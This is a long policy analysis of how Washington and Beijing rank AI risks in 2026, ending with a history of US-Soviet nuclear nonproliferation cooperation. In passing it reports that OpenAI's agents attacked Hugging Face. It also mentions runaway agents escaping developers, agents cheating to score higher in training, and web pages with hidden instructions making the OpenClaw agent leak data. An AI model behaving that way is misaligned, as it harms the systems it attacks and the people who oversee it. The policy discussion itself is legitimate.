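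Trump has usually objected that global rules could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Guardrails that bound China equally would partly meet that objection, so he may have meant what he said about them. But nobody has published any. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting records Trump calling for cooperation on "super intelligence" but describes no mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Even the understanding on military AI is known only from Bessent's remarks, and VOA found no mention of it in written statements from the talks.

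### What Washington has asked of its own companies

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up the first federal arrangement for reviewing advanced models before release. Developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days beforehand. The National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects military networks, decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their "advanced cyber capabilities". According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of AI models.

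The order was still a change of direction. Trump's two earlier major AI orders this term removed regulatory barriers and tried to override state AI laws, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order On Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* (2026). The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) describes the June order as the administration's first direct response to the national security dangers of advanced models.

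An earlier draft had allowed 90 days for the review. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, but Elon Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March, phoned him overnight and that morning. They argued that even a voluntary review of that length would slow American companies relative to Chinese ones, and he cancelled the ceremony. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) gives this account, based on reporting by Semafor and Axios that draws partly on unnamed sources. Trump said publicly that he did not want a "blocker" to get in the way of the American lead over China, which supports the account's main point.

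The final version therefore shows roughly how much delay the White House would accept: 30 days, and only from companies that volunteer.

In practice the government has sometimes gone further. Later in June it used an export control to ban foreign users of Mythos and Fable, which kept both models off the market for weeks. OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress calls the result "de facto licensing", while the administration calls its review framework voluntary. Both can be accurate, since the June order created no licensing power but left the government's powers under other laws in place. The framework is still unpublished, and the Center's report says Congress has demanded its release and campaigners have gone to court for it. Until the administration publishes the text, outsiders cannot tell how much choice a company has or whether officials check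 for anything besides hacking.

The withdrawal of Mythos and Fable is the best evidence that Washington will sometimes put security ahead of commercial speed, but it is less clear which danger officials had in mind. A ban on foreign users could keep a model from criminals abroad or from Chinese engineers, but it would not stop an American criminal or an agent that escapes from its developer.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a less demanding agreement, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Some states are stricter. Illinois, for example, will require developers of frontier models to undergo independent audits from January 2028.

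### Money and staff

CAISI is the government's main civilian body for testing AI models. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, dropping the word "safety". A month later, the Action Plan gave it a large role in testing frontier models for national security risks and asked it to check Chinese models for Communist Party propaganda and censorship. Its staff therefore work both on dangers the two countries share and on their competition.

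The June order gave CAISI's parent agency, NIST, a smaller part. NIST is only consulted on the classified test, while the NSA decides which models are covered. The Treasury leads a new clearinghouse in which agencies and companies are to find and repair software flaws together. The order also told the federal personnel office to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists within 60 days. A president cannot create a budget by executive order, so these instructions show his priorities, which were almost entirely defence against hacking, but not how much he was willing to spend on them.

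### What Washington has given up elsewhere

The administration has made few visible concessions to China for the sake of AI safety. It ruled out discussing chip export controls in New York, and neither government reported exchanging concessions on chips or tariffs for safety measures at the September and November meetings.

Washington has relaxed some restrictions on Chinese technology. It allows Nvidia to sell H200 processors to China under licence, and it has spared DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, though reportedly for commercial or diplomatic reasons. If officials were willing to make concessions in exchange for Chinese safeguards, these decisions would have been an obvious opportunity to ask for some, but no such request appears in public accounts.

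### Divisions in the government and the industry

The June order divided the administration roughly between security and economic officials. National security officials wanted the 90-day review. The callers found allies on the vice-president's staff and at the National Economic Council, which coordinates the president's economic policy. Axios' source credited Sacks and the council's deputy director, Ryan Baasch, with the shorter review and the ban on licensing.

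The Treasury now has much of the responsibility for AI risk, at home and in the talks with China. That gives the dialogue a senior official with access to Trump, but it also makes the people negotiating tariffs and farm purchases responsible for AI safety. Lutnick at the Commerce Department has presented model testing as a contest with an adversary, and Kratsios at the White House is wary of global governance. None of them opposes talking to Beijing about accidents, but a negotiator who wanted more would have to persuade several sceptical offices.

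The AI companies disagree too. OpenAI broadly supported the original order that Musk and Zuckerberg helped stop. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed an open letter, first signed by more than 1,300 AI company employees, that urged Washington to support international efforts to control the pace of the most advanced AI development. At Meta, Zuckerberg lobbied against the longer review in May, but in November his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligence.

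Some members of Congress want far more than the White House does. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, shared Wang's essay and called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence. She said this could not wait until 2027. Her demand is one member's position, and a ban would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The midterms of 3 November have not yet changed what Congress can pass, because the members elected then only take their seats in January.

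### What the public wants

The poll that most directly shows support for cooperation is YouGov's survey of 1,000 registered voters, conducted between 10 and 14 September for NTI and ReThink Media, a non-profit that advises campaigners. According to China Review News Agency's *民意反差* (2026), 79% said that working with China against catastrophic threats from nuclear weapons, AI and bioterrorism served American national security, and 82% supported common safety rules to reduce the danger of engineered pathogens. Only 34% thought the United States should treat China as a rival in developing AI, though the figure was 46% among voters aged 65 and over and 15% among those under 30. Around three-quarters of Republicans supported cooperation.

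The most quoted figure, NTI's announcement that 85% of voters support working with China to reduce AI risks, is weaker evidence than it seems because the question combined cooperation with caution. As the news agency paraphrases it, respondents chose between managing AI responsibly while working with China to reduce the risks, and prioritizing the fastest possible progress. Someone who wanted strict American safety rules but distrusted Beijing would probably have chosen the first answer, as would someone who wanted to stay ahead of China but not if it meant ignoring the risks. NTI also runs unofficial talks with Chinese experts and has an interest in the result, though other polls also find that voters generally prefer caution.

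Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters, in which eight in ten preferred careful development to manage risks and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Respondents were not told that careful development might mean losing the country's lead. In a September 2026 Politico poll that did raise this possibility, 63% of respondents saw a real chance that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind (Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

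Many Americans want AI to be developed safely and also want the United States to lead in it. In a Gallup poll, only 9% wanted the government to develop AI as fast as possible at the expense of safety rules, but 79% thought it important that the United States have more advanced AI than other countries. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults in which most wanted AI development to slow down and most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Both could happen only if China slowed down too, or if the American lead were large enough that the United States could lose some of it and stay ahead.

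When pollsters ask about each goal separately, safety ranks higher than competition. In a September survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the pollster's summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 43% thought it extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in AI.

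Republicans care more than Democrats about the competition, but a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, found that Republican voters wanted Trump to negotiate with China on AI (Rocco, in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*). Trump would probably risk little support among his own voters by agreeing to joint safeguards, as long as opponents could not plausibly say he had given away the US lead.

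### Which danger comes first?

Washington has done the most about hacking. The June order's classified test, clearinghouse and hiring programme all concern cybersecurity, and the order also directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Before the September talks, American officials wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and suggested that companies in both countries police themselves and share information.

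The government ranks biological weapons high in its warnings but has given them less priority in its actions since. The published parts of the June order would not cover a model that could design a pathogen but was poor at hacking. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, but Americans were much more worried about people using it to harm others. The administration also worries more about misuse than about loss of control.

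The spread of dangerous AI to third parties probably ranks second. The limits on Mythos and Fable show that officials will act quickly to keep a model from foreigners, but officials also exempted open-weight models from the review framework, even though anyone abroad can download them. Loss of control seems to rank last, although the June order is poor evidence for this because Trump signed it before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The government has since agreed to the incident channel and signed the September accord, but neither requires an American laboratory to change how it trains or tests a model.

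Washington has not consistently ranked any of the three dangers above staying ahead of China. Officials cut the review period and rejected a pause because of competition with China, and the one costly restriction they imposed on American models was a ban on foreign users. In the worked example, r is the value of the lead Washington might give up. The measures it has accepted so far have an r close to zero, as does an alert about a runaway agent. Slower development would have a higher r, unless American officials came to believe that China would slow down too.

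## How highly does Beijing rank these risks?

The Chinese government reveals less about its budgets and internal arguments than the American government does. The four tests applied to Washington (statements, money and staff, costly rules, and concessions in other fields) therefore give a less complete picture of Beijing. Statements are somewhat better evidence in China, because party officials draft them collectively and repeat the same phrases for years, so a new phrase usually has senior approval. Judged by its statements, the leadership has paid more attention to dangerous AI since 2024. Its binding rules have changed less and deal mostly with political content and social harms.

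### What the leaders have said

In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets long-term policy. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) quotes the plenum's decision, which promised to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" but didn't specify which dangers the systems should cover.

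The Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so leaders, held a study session on AI in April 2025. Xi spoke mainly about self-reliance in chips and software and about using AI throughout the economy. He also called AI's risks unprecedented and asked for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

Xi said much less to Trump that year. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that at Busan in October he mentioned "good prospects for cooperation" on AI without elaborating, and that the American side did not acknowledge discussing AI. *AI Safety in China #25* reports that by February 2026 Chinese state media had referred to "loss of control" of AI after another study session of the top leadership.

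On 17 July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time since it began in 2018. There he launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body of 29 countries that also serves China's bid for influence over global rules (ul Khaliq (2026), in *China’s Xi calls for ‘secure, controllable’ AI as competition with US grows*). The official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), contains four recommendations, with openness and economic growth first and security second. Under security, Xi asked governments to prevent malicious use and keep AI "always under human control", and he repeated the 2025 call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word. In the same passage he objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security too far, a familiar Chinese complaint about American technology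 controls.

A newer point, near the end of the Chinese text, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026), was that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control (*shikong*). Chinese writers use that word loosely, so Xi may not have meant runaway agents. But he linked the danger to the speed of progress, as American AI workers did in their open letter two months later.

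In the passages of his 18 November speech to the APEC summit quoted in AFP's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*, Xi presented AI as a source of growth and regional cooperation. He raised its risks with Trump in private the next day. The official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, after trade, drugs, illegal migration and online fraud and just before Taiwan. That sentence is about safety risks and human control, so it is more specific than the remark in Busan, but AI was still a minor item on a long list.

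The Chinese embassy's statement, as quoted in ANP's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*, repeats Xi's wording about human control but does not mention Trump's plan for joint safety regulations.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Chinese experts have set out their view of these dangers most fully in the AI Safety Governance Framework. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, guided the work, and two bodies under it published version 2.0 in September 2025. They are TC260, which writes many of China's technical standards for AI, and the national computer emergency centre. Specialists from universities, laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed.

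Version 1.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2024, mentioned AI "developing self-awareness beyond human control" as an extreme scenario, as paraphrased in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Version 2.0 is more practical. It asks developers to keep humans in charge of final decisions at critical stages and suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations (Sheehan and Singer, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025).

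The drafters also wrote at more length about weapons. They noted that AI models learn from broad collections of text that may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that some systems can look up more. In a passage quoted by China Daily, they said extremists or terrorists could use such systems to learn how to "design, manufacture, synthesize and use" these weapons. Their main technical remedy is to remove sensitive material from the training data, but this would do little to stop a system from looking up the same material later, which is part of the danger they describe.

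They warned that open-weight models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Sheehan and Singer consider this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. The only countermeasure they proposed was better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another.

The framework is weak evidence of Beijing's priorities, because it lists nearly 30 risks without ranking them and is not binding. It is better evidence that Beijing's concern is sincere. The CAC released it during China's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, and the following week took a different initiative, on spreading the use of AI, to the United Nations. A government that wanted only to impress foreigners would probably have taken the framework to the United Nations instead. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the drafters were writing mainly for Chinese ministries, standards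 bodies and developers.

Officials have kept working on it. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that TC260 had issued version 3.0 and that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks.

### What Chinese law requires

Beijing already has a power that Trump's June order expressly withheld from American officials. Chinese rules require companies to test AI systems before release and label AI-generated content, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must also file their algorithms and security assessments with the CAC.

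China's tests of AI models have mostly looked for other risks. Sheehan and Singer identify control over politically sensitive content as the core driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, an AI safety standard from the standards committee TC260 mentioned in 2024 the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but the committee removed the reference from a later draft. They also report that safety tests by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, covered hazardous chemicals but classed them as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography.

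That classification affects what a test can find. A content test checks whether a model produces forbidden text, so it could miss uplift spread across a series of answers that each look harmless.

Newer rules have mostly responded to visible social problems. In 2026 the government banned AI "partners" for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. An earlier draft of the rules on AI companions targeted emotional dependence and manipulation.

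The authorities also reacted quickly when an AI agent called OpenClaw became popular in China early in the year. In mid-March the computer emergency centre warned that web pages could carry hidden instructions that made the agent leak data. A week later the Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the software's mascot, which warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*). The manual's title got more than a million views on RedNote, a Chinese social network. These warnings show that Chinese security agencies take agents seriously, but the risks they described were data leaks and misinformation rather than loss of control.

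TC260's later report on threats from agents also concentrates on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, although it includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. The committee proposed eight new standards and prioritised six for the next one to two years. If it makes the limits on autonomy compulsory, China would have rules against a form of loss of control before the United States.

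China's national emergency plan, which the government revised in early 2025, also mentions AI safety alongside dangers such as pandemics and cyberattacks. That gives officials a reason to prepare, but mentioning a risk is a smaller step than running an exercise in which a laboratory has to shut down a runaway system.

### Institutions and money

China's nearest equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), founded in early 2025. It is a network of existing institutions and has no power to regulate companies. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA brought together leading experts but faced obstacles in turning their ambitions into influence. No budget for it seems to be public, so we cannot compare its funding with the $10 million that Congress set aside for CAISI's predecessor.

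The association does have access to official platforms. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse (Concordia AI's *Special Edition*). Premier Li Qiang had opened the conference. This suggests that discussing the subject has political approval, which Chinese scientists need before they can do much about it.

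State experts have also ranked the dangers more explicitly than the leaders have. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability) but gave it medium-to-low priority, because it thought this unlikely in the near term. The think tank also found, according to the report, that most of the coding models it tested had too few safeguards against misuse for hacking. The government's arms control white paper from the same period discussed the combination of AI and chemicals with both civilian and military uses, but did not address AI's role in hacking or in biological and nuclear weapons.

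Both documents predate the break-in at Hugging Face, and the think tank might now judge the near-term likelihood differently. CAICT has invited Chinese companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The invitation suggests that these tests are voluntary, unlike the CAC's.

### What Chinese laboratories test and publish

Chinese research on the safety of frontier models was already substantial in 2024. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month over the previous half-year and identified 11 research groups that had written a large share of them. Some of this research examined whether models could help with biological or chemical weapons, and some examined whether models sought power. The count measures what researchers find interesting, and a laboratory can publish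 good safety research without applying it to its own products.

By 2026 companies had also begun to change their practices. Concordia AI reported that Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, that ByteDance set up a new safety department and that DeepSeek described how it stops agents from cheating to score higher in training. Z.ai and MiniMax also had to discuss AI safety in their stock market listing documents, which gives outsiders another way to compare the companies' promises with their conduct. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether these companies acted on their own initiative or because regulators had asked them to.

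Models' safeguards against misuse improved in early 2026, but Concordia AI's monitoring found that their safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after relaunching its monitoring platform, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It monitors developers around the world, so neither finding is specifically about China. But a regulator in Beijing could read both, and the warning about loss of control came the following month.

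### How closely do the two countries' documents match?

Siddiqui and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of what the two countries have written about AI risks. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards, company white papers and the technical papers that accompany new models. Researchers who could read both languages read them line by line and marked 430 passages according to the risk or policy they discussed. They then graded the overlap on each subject as "strong" if nearly all the material showed the same understanding, "moderate" if there were also key differences, and "weak" if most of it showed different understandings.

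The researchers gave a "strong" grade to only two risks, unreliable systems and users being told too little about how a system works. Neither could cause mass deaths by itself. The researchers graded dangerous capabilities "moderate", but the details varied considerably.

| Subject | What Siddiqui and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Fairly strong overlap, though American documents mention them more often |
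| Hacking with AI | Some common ground; American documents also express concern about helping adversaries |
| Autonomy, self-replication and evading human control | Some evidence of concern in China, far more discussion in the United States |
| Theft of model weights | Common ground on preventing it |

They recommended that the two governments discuss how to test models for capabilities relevant to national security and how to keep advanced AI from non-state actors. Bessent's agenda for the 2026 talks was similar.

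The study has several limits. Two researchers graded each overlap independently and settled disagreements by discussion, but the team did not calculate formal agreement statistics, so readers cannot tell how often different people would have reached the same grade. The Chinese and American samples also come from different kinds of author. Companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese passages (about 48%), whereas the executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American ones (about 85%). Many of the executive branch passages came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked.

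The American half of the comparison is based on a policy that no longer exists, and the Chinese half predates every version of the safety framework. The gap on loss of control has probably narrowed since 2024, because Chinese officials now write about it more and the current American administration avoids the word "safety". Even if the two governments described a danger in the same way, and accurately, both could still do nothing about it.

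### What has Beijing been willing to give up?

Beijing, like Washington, has made no visible concession in another field in exchange for AI safety. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that observers read as setting out China's conditions. According to the Center for American Progress, CCTV asked the United States to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and to show that any rules worked on American companies before asking China to restrict its models. CCTV also suggested joint testing of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

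Beijing may also have aims unrelated to safety. Before the May summit, Kyle Chan expected Xi to seek a limit on American efforts to hold back China's AI industry, along with recognition as a leader in global AI governance (Hass and Chan, in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*).

If those were his aims, he has not insisted on them. China agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel in September even though Greer had ruled out discussing chip controls. Washington announced tougher restrictions on AI chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, but Xi still asked Trump for more coordination on AI risks. This is evidence that Beijing values the talks for their own sake, but the evidence is modest because China gives up little by talking, and Xi also wanted stable relations with Washington for trade.

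### Is the concern real, or does development come first?

People who think Beijing's concern is real and growing can point to a general promise in 2024, a detailed technical framework in 2025, and Xi's warning about loss of control in 2026. The state press has also given space to the argument that the two countries face common threats. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026), published in China Daily, quotes Fred Teng, the president of an American public affairs institute, calling cooperation on such threats "responsible self-protection".

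Sceptics reply that the party has more important goals. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the party treats AI above all as a source of national strength, which limits what Chinese companies and scientists can do, and that parts of its idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Translation can hide this difference because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An official who promises AI *anquan* may be thinking of pathogens, leaked data or banned political opinions. The Foreign Ministry's comment on the May summit also fits the sceptical reading, since its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, mentioned development first when he said that the two countries should promote the development of AI and improve its governance.

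The evidence supports both readings because they concern different questions. Sheehan and Singer judge that China gives more weight to development than to risk, in both rhetoric and practice. They also think its new technical work may give substance to safety language that had been mostly symbolic. The party wants to stay in power, which gives it a reason to fear losing control of AI. That motive gives it much less reason to guard against a danger that would kill people without threatening censorship or political order, and it also gives Beijing a reason to keep any serious accident secret.

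### The two capitals compared

| Threat | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Prominent in the 2025 Action Plan, with less action since | Detailed warnings in the 2025 framework, but little in binding rules |
| Hacking by criminals and terrorists | First in practice: a classified test, a clearinghouse and more specialists | Public warnings about agents; draft export controls cite attacks on infrastructure |
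| Loss of control | Last in practice: research and the incident channel | Xi's personal attention since July 2026, but mostly non-binding guidance |
| Spread to third parties | Cut foreign users off from two American models, but exempted open-weight models from review | Proposed controls on the largest models, with generous treatment of open ones |
| All of these against AI development | Staying ahead of China comes first | Growth and self-reliance come first |

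The two governments' views are closest on misuse by non-state actors, which officials in both countries have described in similar terms. Xi has been clearer than Trump about loss of control, but the serious incidents made public so far have involved American AI agents. If Chinese officials still think a serious loss of control is unlikely in the near term, they will expect little benefit from burdensome precautions in their own laboratories.

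## How did the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate against nuclear proliferation?

Supporters of joint management often point to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to keep nuclear weapons from other countries while preparing for nuclear war against each other. They made a series of bargains over more than two decades. The first attempt failed, and the most important agreement took about five years to reach.

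After the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed in the 1940s, the United States and the Soviet Union guarded their nuclear technology closely. In the 1950s they began sharing it with allies and soon afterwards worked together to create the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), a summary of research by Jeffrey Colgan and Nicholas Miller. The IAEA, founded in 1957, runs safeguards, which are inspections and records that show whether a country has diverted civilian nuclear material to weapons. Moscow promised China a sample atomic bomb in 1957 but withdrew the offer in 1959 as the two countries fell out.

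### Moscow refuses to act against China

In July 1963 President John F. Kennedy sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate a ban on most nuclear tests. He also told Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's bomb programme or accept American action against it. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind, but some of his officials were certainly considering force. Their options included covert military operations, according to the National Security Archive (2001), a private research group in Washington that publishes declassified documents. Another of the group's articles, *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014), reports that some officials were even interested in arranging with Moscow to bomb the sites by "accident".

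Khrushchev would not admit to Harriman that he was worried about China acquiring nuclear weapons. According to a document released by the National Security Archive, American analysts who reviewed Soviet statements soon afterwards found no particular concern, in public or in private, about a small Chinese nuclear arsenal. Khrushchev may have been hiding his concern. China was already criticizing him for signing the test ban, and joining the Americans against another communist state would have made that criticism more convincing.

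In a University of Chicago thesis, Wang (2020) argues that Kennedy wanted the test ban partly because he hoped to use Soviet influence to hold back China's nuclear programme. But by 1963, Moscow had very little influence in Beijing.

President Lyndon Johnson's advisers had decided against an unprovoked American attack on China's nuclear sites, but in September 1964 they again asked the Soviet Union to discuss joint action. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, replied that his government already took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested one on 16 October. In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear sites. This time the Americans gave no encouragement, so the two superpowers never sought to stop China at the same time.

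### Giving up a NATO fleet

China's test made American officials more worried about which country would be next. Johnson asked a committee led by Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defence, to review the government's policy. In January 1965 the committee recommended doing much more to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, even to friendly countries, and it wanted Soviet help. Johnson kept the report secret, partly because its advice conflicted with his government's plans for West Germany.

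Those plans centred on the Multilateral Force, a proposed fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews drawn from several NATO countries. The United States would have kept a veto over firing the missiles. American officials hoped that a share in the fleet would satisfy West Germany and remove any temptation to build its own bomb. Soviet officials, whose country Germany had invaded only two decades earlier, saw the fleet as a first step towards a German bomb.

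This dispute held up a treaty for years. The State Department's *April 1963* list of documents shows that American officials had a draft declaration against transferring nuclear weapons by that month. In August 1965 they proposed a full treaty that would still have allowed some kind of NATO force. A month later, the Soviet Union proposed a draft that would have ruled out any such force.

By then Johnson had stopped pressing his allies to accept the fleet, and in late 1966 American negotiators agreed to wording that excluded it. The two sides could then settle the central articles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under Article I, states with nuclear weapons promise not to transfer the weapons, or control over them, to anyone, directly or indirectly, and not to help other states make them. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire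 them.

Moscow made concessions too. The United States already kept nuclear weapons in West Germany and other allied countries, guarded by American troops. The treaty did not mention this practice, and American officials told Soviet officials that they understood it to be legal. Moscow did not object, and it did not prevent NATO from setting up a Nuclear Planning Group, where West Germany could discuss nuclear strategy without controlling any weapons. The Soviet Union also gave up the right to arm its own allies with nuclear weapons, though this was probably a small sacrifice after its experience with China.

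The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1967, but they left the article on inspections blank because Western European governments wanted to keep their own inspection system. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. West Germany did not ratify it until 1975, after a long argument at home over whether the treaty made it a second-class state.

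### Persuading the exporters

The NPT did little to stop its members from selling technology that a buyer could use to make a bomb. In May 1974 India, which had not signed the treaty, tested a nuclear device that it called peaceful. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told the Canadian foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy", according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

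Kissinger had earlier been dismissive of the NPT. At a staff meeting in August 1974, he agreed to seek common rules among exporters, but he did not want the United States to act alone against a danger that threatened many countries before it threatened America. He wanted to approach Moscow and Paris first.

The Soviet Union was easier to persuade than France. It was not yet a major nuclear exporter, so it had fewer sales to lose. The State Department raised the subject on 17 October in a telegram to its embassy in Moscow, *Nuclear Safeguards Consultations* (1974). American officials worried that Moscow would dislike being the only communist government in a group of American allies, so they planned to say that Soviet allies could join later. By 21 December the Soviet Union had agreed to attend the talks.

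France did not agree to join until the following April. It had refused to sign the NPT and did not want to join what poorer countries might call a cartel. But West Germany would not join without France, and American officials expected the same of Japan, so France could set conditions. Kissinger accepted that the group would decide by consensus, keep its meetings confidential and leave existing contracts alone.

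Seven countries met in London in April 1975. A White House memorandum by Elliott and Lodal, *Follow-on Nuclear Suppliers Conference*, dates the meeting to 23 April, while the National Security Archive gives 25 April. By November, about 18 months after India's nuclear test, the countries had agreed on guidelines to require IAEA safeguards on a list of exports and to show restraint in selling technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used fuel, the two main ways to obtain material for a bomb.

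The supplier countries disagreed about how much inspection to demand. Canada wanted full-scope safeguards, which cover every nuclear facility in the buyer's country. France would accept inspections only of what the exporter had supplied and of material produced with it. Kissinger had included full-scope safeguards in his original proposals but did not press for them because he feared losing France. A British record of a talk with the Soviet delegation, *Pages 4-5 from FCO 66844 Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy 1976* (2023), shows that the Russians also doubted whether some American proposals were practical and wanted the IAEA to take steps at the same time.

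The guidelines were voluntary and did not cover dual-use goods, which have both civilian and nuclear uses. In 1978–79 British officials discovered that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network had tried to buy dual-use electrical equipment for machines that enrich uranium.

The group added three more communist states in 1976 but stopped meeting in 1978 because its members could not agree on full-scope safeguards, which France blocked. It resumed only after the Gulf War revealed how far Iraq's nuclear programme had advanced, and it then adopted those safeguards.

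### The warning about South Africa

In early August 1977 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told President Jimmy Carter that South Africa had built a nuclear test site and asked for "energetic efforts" to stop it, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa’s Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). A Soviet satellite had spotted the site in the Kalahari Desert about a week earlier. South Africa had drilled two 750-foot shafts there for underground explosions, according to *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*, a press report carried by the History News Network. Brezhnev also wrote to the British prime minister.

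American officials were cautious at first. In *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa* (Christopher, 1977), dated 10 August, acting secretary of state Warren Christopher drafted a reply saying there was no evidence that South Africa was preparing a test. He asked Moscow for the site's coordinates, size and layout, and complained that the Soviet government had publicised the matter, since Washington had avoided public comment when it raised sensitive cases with Moscow.

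Within days the Americans had confirmed the Soviet report. Philip Farley's *The South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977), a State Department memorandum dated 13 August, called the site a probable test facility. Farley proposed that the United States and France, South Africa's main nuclear suppliers, demand an inspection, and that Washington end all nuclear cooperation if South Africa refused. He also wanted to warn Israel not to associate itself with South Africa over the matter. Carter told Brezhnev on 15 August that American reconnaissance supported the Soviet findings, according to Papers Past's *S.A. action eases East-West strain*, a newspaper report from that month.

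The Soviet tip clearly sped up the American response, though the British press account suggests that the United States already had similar satellite pictures. Either its analysts had missed their significance or officials had not yet acted on them.

South Africa said that it did not have or intend to develop nuclear explosives and would not test any. On 22 August, Christopher passed these assurances to Ambassador Dobrynin, who called them a first step in the right direction (telegram published as *Dobrynin Informed About South African Assurances*).

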